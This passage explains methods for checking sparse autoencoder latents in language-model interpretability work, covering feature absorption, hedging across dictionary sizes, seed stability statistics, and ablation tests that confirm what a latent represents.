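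This tests the encoder, but the effect on the output depends on the decoder direction. To test that, an analyst can train a linear classifier to detect the suspected second feature, using examples in which the two features are independent, since otherwise the classifier may mix them too. The analyst then removes the classifier's direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeats the ablation. In *A is for Absorption*, removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's decoder direction eliminated the latent's large effect on naming the first letter.

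The analyst should also repeat the analysis with several dictionary sizes and limits on active latents. If a latent's direction changes when a wider dictionary adds a latent for a related feature, hedging is a likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose comparing, across limits, the average similarity between decoder directions, which rises sharply when too few latents are active. This comparison is better for ruling out a limit that is clearly too low than for finding the best one.

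*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. When training several autoencoders takes too much compute, statistics from a single run can roughly indicate which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues combined six such statistics, including how close a latent's direction is to its nearest neighbours, and ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several seeds and built a new dictionary from the most stable ones, with little loss of reconstruction quality.

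Benchmarks with known features, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), can be used to test how well a training method separates correlated and hierarchical features, but not to determine what a particular latent in a real network represents. If removing a latent changes the output, the analyst should also change the labeled feature in the input text while holding the correlated one fixed. If the output then stays the same, the latent's effect probably came from something other than the feature in its label.
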